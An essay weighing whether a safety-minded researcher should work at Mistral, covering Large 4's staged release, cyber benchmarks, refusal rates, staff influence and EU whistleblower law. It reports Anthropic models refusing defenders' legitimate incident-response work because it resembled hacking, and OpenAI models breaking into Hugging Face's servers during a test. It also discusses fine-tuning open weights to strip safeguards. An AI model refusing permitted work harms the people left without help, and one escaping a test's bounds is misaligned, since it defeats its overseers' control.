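Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 without releasing the weights. Meanwhile, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Mistral released the weights on 29 October.

Bengio and colleagues note that this kind of staged release can help find malfunctions and weaknesses before a model is widely available. This release was a clear improvement on Large 3, for which the Future of Life Institute found no outside testing before release. But on the first day, before the testers could have finished, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It also continued training the model in the meantime. Unless it kept sending the testers new versions, they examined a weaker model than the one the public received. An applicant should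 ask what the testers found and whether any result would have stopped the release.

The preview scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch real flaws in open-source software. Mistral called this the highest score of any model, but acknowledged that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. So the result does not show that Large 4 is better at hacking than they are. Vals AI, which runs another security benchmark, also counts a provider's refusals as failures. This makes sense for customers who need the work done, but it makes the scores a poor guide to underlying ability.

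The released version scored slightly lower, at 79% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The difference is about four of the test's 131 tasks and probably means nothing.

CyberGym-E2E is one of three tests in the Cyber Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September. The other two concern finding security flaws in application code and repairing them without breaking the program. Large 4 scored 51% on the whole index. Stock told Nolan that it was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular", but Mistral's own chart puts two Chinese open models above it:

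| Open model | Developer | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 57% | 76% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 56% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 51% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 50% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 36% | 29% |

This helps Mistral's defence, because attackers had no obvious reason to wait for Large 4. Artificial Analysis also found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. The users most likely to want a European model instead of a Chinese one are banks, ministries and hospitals, because they have rules about where their data goes and criminals don't. Large 4 probably added little to what attackers could already do, and somewhat more to what European defenders could do.

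This conclusion is tentative, because the Cyber Index covers defensive work and Artificial Analysis does not ask any model to build a working exploit. As Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains, an attacker must both find a weakness and design an exploit that uses it, so a model could rank third on the index and first at attacking. Large 4 clearly has some offensive skill. It solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, which come from security competitions, and customers already use it to look for ways to break into their own applications. But attackers had alternatives for offensive work too. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits.

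The comparison also covers only cyberattacks. A model can be unremarkable at hacking and still be the best open model for planning work with a dangerous pathogen, and the Cyber Index would not show this.

Finally, marginal risk is a convenient standard for developers because Mistral, DeepSeek and Xiaomi can each justify a new release by pointing to the others' existing models. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable.

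### What the refusal rate means

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, up from about 95% for the preview. The requests are the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets: JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 94%, while GLM-5.3 refused 87% and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused 51%.

Large 3 had refused only 21% of requests in the AIR-Bench group that includes cybersecurity. The two figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but the change is too large to dismiss. It suggests Mistral can make its models much more careful when it tries. The new behaviour will stop casual misuse through Mistral's own service and any company that runs the model unaltered.

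Refusals offer much less protection against a determined attacker, who can download the weights and train the model to stop refusing. Even an unaltered model cannot verify a user's intentions. Large 4 agrees to reproduce a flaw for someone who says they want to patch it, but reproducing the flaw could also be an attacker's first step. A more useful test would measure how much dangerous help the model gives after a skilled team has tried to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues say developers of open models should do additional testing for this reason.

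### The case for defenders

Security teams have good reasons to want such a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai. A month earlier, an American export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models for nearly three weeks. Stock is right that nobody can cut off access once the weights are public, but that includes access by criminals.

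Mistral's claim to be useful here has some outside support. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's revised tests exposed weaknesses in programming but supported the company's claims about cybersecurity. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, plans to test the model in depth. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, calls this overstated. Defenders still have to install each patch, and many organisations are slow to do so.

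Mistral's preview also showed that defenders do not need a fully public release. For three weeks, Mistral gave vetted partners a less restricted model while withholding the weights from everyone else. It could have continued this arrangement and licensed the weights privately to organisations that need to run the model on their own machines. That would have served the emergency teams and ministries in its examples. Small companies, academics and volunteers who maintain open-source software would have lost out, and their interests are a real part of the case for openness. Those interests may well justify publishing a model that adds little to what attackers already have, but they would be a poor reason to publish one well ahead of every other open model, which is what Mistral is trying to build.

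### Would someone else do the job?

Mistral will fill most of its vacancies whether or not a particular researcher applies. If the next candidate would do the same work equally well, declining the job won't affect what Mistral builds or how quickly.

80,000 Hours thinks the argument that someone else would take the job anyway is weak. A job offer is some evidence that the candidate would do better work than the runner-up. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so another able applicant increases the total work done. And if the work is harmful, there is a strong common-sense case against doing it, even if someone else will.

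The points about talent are persuasive for specialised research jobs, where the runner-up may be much weaker or may not exist, but they matter less for jobs that hundreds of people could do. The moral point is separate because it assumes that the work is harmful on balance. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much, but that difficulty doesn't justify assuming that the next candidate would have contributed nothing.

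Some of its anonymous advisers think one person's effect is tiny. One agrees that speeding up AI is bad but thinks a single engineer or researcher usually makes little difference, which better safety research or useful experience can easily outweigh. Another points out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would have been an increase of 1 in 6,000.

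Other advisers disagree strongly. One argues that the field is small and its talent extremely concentrated, so top researchers individually contribute a large share of progress. Another thinks the harm of hastening dangerous AI completely outweighs benefits such as influence over colleagues.

The figure of 1 in 6,000 is too low for this decision. Mistral's science team has about 300 people, so an average member does about 1 in 300 of its research. That share is a better guide to a hire's effect on what Mistral releases, though 1 in 6,000 is better for estimating the effect on the whole field.

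### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that a new hire raises Mistral's research output by 0.5%, somewhat more than an average member of the team, and that the next candidate would have supplied half of that. These numbers are invented. If progress is proportional to research output, a year's progress arrives sooner by:

365 days × 0.005 × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.9 days

A delay of less than a day seems a weak reason to turn down a job, but the calculation omits several factors, some of which strengthen the case for declining and some of which weaken it.

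This estimate probably overstates the effect of an ordinary hire, because progress also depends on computing power, and researchers may wait weeks for a free cluster to test a good idea. It also covers Mistral's progress, and the effect on the frontier of AI is much smaller. But an exceptional researcher might speed up progress by several percent, or find a method that other companies copy.

If fifty researchers took such jobs, each reasoning that one more hire would matter little, and each added the same amount, together they would make a year's progress arrive about 40 days sooner.

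How much danger an earlier release adds depends on what attackers can already download, not just on the number of days. Releasing an open model a day earlier hardly matters if they can already get a better one. It matters more if the model is the first of its kind, and in that case whether Mistral releases it at all may matter far more than the timing.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits of joining. A researcher who persuaded Mistral to spend two more weeks testing a single model before release would offset about fifteen years of this speed-up.

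## Whether a researcher could change Mistral from inside

A researcher who changed what Mistral tests or releases could do good that far outweighs the harm of a day's acceleration. That would require much room for improvement at Mistral, some means for the researcher to improve it, leaders who are willing to listen, and a researcher who keeps their own judgement and is ready to leave. The first condition is met, since by June 2026 Mistral had published neither a safety framework nor any tests for severe risks, but the others are less certain.

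### What an employee could use

EU law probably gives a researcher the best chance of changing Mistral from inside. If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral has a legal duty to assess its severe risks, and the Code of Practice commits the company to resourcing that work. A researcher whose colleague wants to skip a test can then point to the company's legal obligations as well as their own concerns. But Mistral writes its own framework and has a lot of freedom in deciding which risks are acceptable. If its leaders see the duty as a formality, they can hire someone just to write the required documents.

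Control of pre-release testing is also valuable. Whoever runs the tests chooses what to measure, how hard to try to strip out the safeguards, and what goes into the report that executives read. Mistral left 23 days between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights, so there is already a period in which a bad result could affect the release.

The period before a model's release matters more at Mistral than at a closed company. 80,000 Hours argues that insiders can do better safety research because they have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed collaborators. Mistral's insiders lose much of this advantage on release day, when any university can download the flagship model and study it. Before then, only staff and invited testers can examine it, and Mistral can still hold it back.

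Business customers would support some of this work, since a bank that lets an AI agent handle payments needs to know that the agent won't follow a stranger's instructions. They are unlikely to press for tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

Finally, Mistral is fairly small, with more than 800 employees as of June 2026, according to its careers page. A new hire could plausibly get to know the people who decide on releases, and might be the company's only specialist in severe risks. They would then have a lot of say over technical details but few allies in a dispute.

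### Would the leaders listen?

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, already accepts that AI agents can do things their owners don't expect. A researcher could therefore present a test for scheming as a test of whether containment works, which Mensch would have trouble dismissing. The rise in refusals between Large 3 and Large 4 is also encouraging, though it is unclear who or what prompted it.

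A researcher is much more likely to persuade Mistral to improve a test or allow a few extra weeks before a release than to keep a flagship model's weights private. Mistral says it was founded to put "frontier AI in everyone's hands", and openness is also a selling point. Its careers page lists "Ship early and accelerate" among the company's values, along with "Reason with rigor". Slogans are weak evidence of how people behave, but Mistral has made its priorities clear to candidates.

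### What staff have achieved elsewhere

The most dramatic case of employee power at an AI company came in autumn 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, for allegedly being dishonest. Staff threatened to leave, Altman returned, and he then replaced the board. The employees won because they acted together and the company was worth little without them. But they were defending its leadership, which had little to do with caution. A group that wanted to restrain a profitable company would find it harder to recruit colleagues.

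OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, wanted restraint or at least resources. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing power but reportedly never delivered it. In spring 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Those researchers had seniority and a public commitment from leaders who said they shared their concern. Mistral's leaders are more sceptical, so a new hire there would have even less reason to trust an informal promise of computing power.

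The employee letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could slow automated AI research if necessary. It did not ask for an immediate pause. GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the list of signatories, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 entries on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. One signatory worked at Mistral and signed anonymously. Two days later the list had grown to 1,273, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) still named Mistral AI among the employers.

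One signature from a company of 800 is very few, but signatures aren't a reliable measure of what staff think. The letter was addressed to Washington, and a researcher in Paris may see no reason to ask a foreign government to set the pace of their work. The Mistral signatory's anonymity also proves little, since 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Still, someone who joins Mistral probably won't find many colleagues who share their worries.

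Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed the letter, and the blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both companies endorsed it. The letter therefore shows that employees can strengthen a position their leaders are already willing to take, but at Mistral they would first have to change the leaders' minds.

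Accidents may change a lab's behavior more than letters do. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, after break-ins by their models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, describes the pauses as partly a response to growing concern, including among staff. But Altman said that the breach at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". If Mistral has a similar incident, a researcher who already has test results and a detailed plan may quickly bring about changes that they couldn't before.

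In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first." Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with parts of this. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that within days the heads of several leading companies had called for a slowdown. Coxon's resignation was not the only cause, since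 Amodei had signed the July letter and Altman had already talked of pacing development.

By November the dissent had spread. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and found that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These concessions are real but limited, and outsiders can't tell how much they resulted from staff pressure.

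Little of this would carry over to Mistral. Coxon's resignation was so damaging because people at Anthropic say AI could kill everyone and still build it. Mensch doesn't say AI could kill everyone, so a Mistral employee who resigned couldn't expose the same contradiction. Local opinion may also be less receptive. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at a public research institute in Paris, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). He thinks fears of extinction are common among young company staff in Silicon Valley but not among researchers. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's job leading alignment research, but a newcomer in Paris will still encounter the attitude.

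The French public might listen more readily. In a poll commissioned by CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, 42% of respondents wanted to pause AI development or slow it significantly, and 8% wanted to speed it up. A well-documented resignation could also embarrass Mistral in front of the ministries and armed forces it depends on as customers.

### A careful few at a careless company

80,000 Hours last substantially revised its advice in August 2024. It recommends companies that acknowledge catastrophic risks and have teams working on them, and roles aimed directly at those risks, such as alignment research, threat modelling, release policies and information security. It advises against most other jobs unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. It says influencing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining, though it can be a bonus.

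Mistral does badly on the first recommendation. The second leaves room for a few jobs there, because 80,000 Hours thinks someone in the right role can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. One of its suggestions, protecting model weights from theft, matters a great deal at Anthropic but much less at Mistral, which will soon publish most of the weights worth stealing. The advice also predates the Code of Practice, which gives employees at a sceptical company leverage they lacked in 2024.

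Some safety researchers go further and think safety-minded staff matter most at a careless company. Anthropic already employs many people who would install a sensible safeguard, so one more adds little, while a careless developer may have almost none. A few such people with a small budget could run basic tests, monitor how the company uses its own models and adopt outsiders' methods, as long as they kept the cost low and did not obstruct their colleagues' work.

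Useful safeguards, such as a test that can delay a release, tend to obstruct somebody's work, and a few people without support from above may lose every dispute over them. They would need unusual political skill as well as technical skill. The argument for joining also assumes that the careless company will build something dangerous. Mistral hasn't clearly done so yet, so the benefit of having such people there depends on whether it catches up or publishes the first open model with some new harmful ability. Neither would be surprising within a few years if Mensch is right about his next generation of models.

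### Keeping one's judgement

A researcher can also stop wanting to change the company. 80,000 Hours warns that people absorb their colleagues' views. It thought a complete reversal unlikely because the leading companies were at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but that is less reassuring at Mistral. Pay adds to the pressure, since packages often include shares and reward people for staying. Mistral's shares don't trade publicly, so an employee may have much of their wealth tied to the company's success.

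The job can change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other ones. Contracts may also restrict employees after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The guide mostly recommends ordinary precautions, such as keeping savings and friends outside the company and regularly asking whether it is time to leave.

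It also suggests spending nearly all one's time on doing the job well, because colleagues give more weight to criticism from a high performer, and a bad argument about catastrophe can make them take caution less seriously. This is good advice for a tester, but it is awkward for someone who trains models, because they would earn their credibility by making the models stronger.

### What EU law gives whistleblowers

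The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 that has included breaches of the AI Act. Workers need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report it inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office has a secure channel for anonymous reports. The employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish them for reporting. If it takes any such action against them after a report, it must prove that it had another reason. Workers cannot sign these rights away in a confidentiality agreement.

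The protection for going to the press is narrower. The worker must generally report to the authorities first and wait for a response, usually up to three months, unless they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Mistral has gone from preview to open weights in 23 days, so it could release a model's weights before the wait is over.

The larger gap is that a release can be dangerous without breaking the Act. Mistral might run every required test, judge the risk acceptable and release the model. French law helps here because it also protects people who report threats to the general interest, even when no one has broken a rule. Staff in Mistral's offices outside France would need to check their local law. No legal protection obliges a company to promote a whistleblower or listen to them afterwards.

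### Four kinds of job

| Job | What it could improve | Effect on acceleration | Say over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Little directly | Large | Some, for senior staff |
| Product safeguards | Resistance to jailbreaks and hijacked agents | Moderate, since reliable agents sell better | Little |
| Severe-risk testing | Knowledge of a model's dangers before release | Small | Potentially the most |
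| Public policy | Mistral's requests to lawmakers | Small, but could weaken the rules | Little |

Severe-risk testing looks like the best job, but Mistral's safety team job ads don't mention it, so an applicant may have to persuade the company to create the role. Working on product safeguards is the realistic alternative. A person hired to stop prompt injection could gradually take on tests for cyberattacks or scheming, which use similar skills, although customers' needs would come first.

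Public policy jobs are riskier than they look. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff at AI companies often do useful work, but points out that they help shape the rules for their own employer. At Mistral, a junior lobbyist who privately favoured a strict threshold for systemic risk might have to lobby for a looser one.

### How likely would success have to be?

The earlier calculation assumed that a year's work by a new researcher brings Mistral's progress forward by 0.9 days. Suppose the same person might also persuade Mistral to delay one release by 21 days for testing. If a day of delay is worth as much as a day of progress costs, the two balance when:

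chance of success = 0.9 ÷ 21 ≈ 4.3%

The researcher needs about a one in 23 chance (4.3%) of winning the delay, which seems achievable for someone who runs the tests but very optimistic for someone who trains models and raises objections informally. This must be in addition to the chance the next candidate would have had. If that candidate would have had a 3% chance of winning the same delay, the researcher needs 7.3%.

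However, a day of delay and a day of faster progress are not equal in value. A delay holds back one model while Mistral's researchers carry on with the next, whereas faster progress can bring forward every later model. If the 0.9 days applied to five successive releases, the total would be 4.5 days, and the break-even chance would rise to about 21%.

Other differences favour the researcher. Three weeks of testing may reveal a flaw that Mistral can fix, which is worth much more than three weeks of waiting. The researcher can also push to delay the one model that would give attackers something new, while most of the releases an ordinary hire speeds up would matter little. But an extra three weeks does almost no good if Mistral ignores the test results. The sum is useful mainly for showing that a researcher needs some chance of real influence to outweigh an ordinary hire's acceleration, and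 that a small chance can be enough.

### Working on the problem from outside

The EU AI Office has the most direct power over Mistral. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and seek fines, and its staff deal with every large developer that sells in Europe. The work suits people who can read a safety assessment and notice what is missing. The office usually hires only EU citizens, pays less than a company and works slowly.

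The UK AI Security Institute is a better fit for researchers who want to run experiments. 80,000 Hours lists it among the top alternatives to company jobs, with both research and governance roles. It also notes that government bodies struggle to recruit because they can't match company pay. The institute already tests open-weight models, so someone there could study Mistral's releases without contributing to them, but it has no authority over what a French company publishes.

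Paris has two smaller options. SaferAI, which scored companies' safety frameworks, suits someone who wants to work on risk management and expose weak practice. CeSIA focuses on replacing voluntary commitments with binding ones. It coordinated a call for international "red lines" on AI, signed by 12 Nobel laureates and 11 former heads of state, and says the EU's Code of Practice incorporates some of its contributions. It advertised three jobs in May 2026, in policy analysis, communications and operations, so it may have less to offer an engineer.

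People in these organisations can criticise Mistral openly and can affect several companies at once. They would usually see a new model later than Mistral's own testers, and only the AI Office could do more than ask the company to wait.
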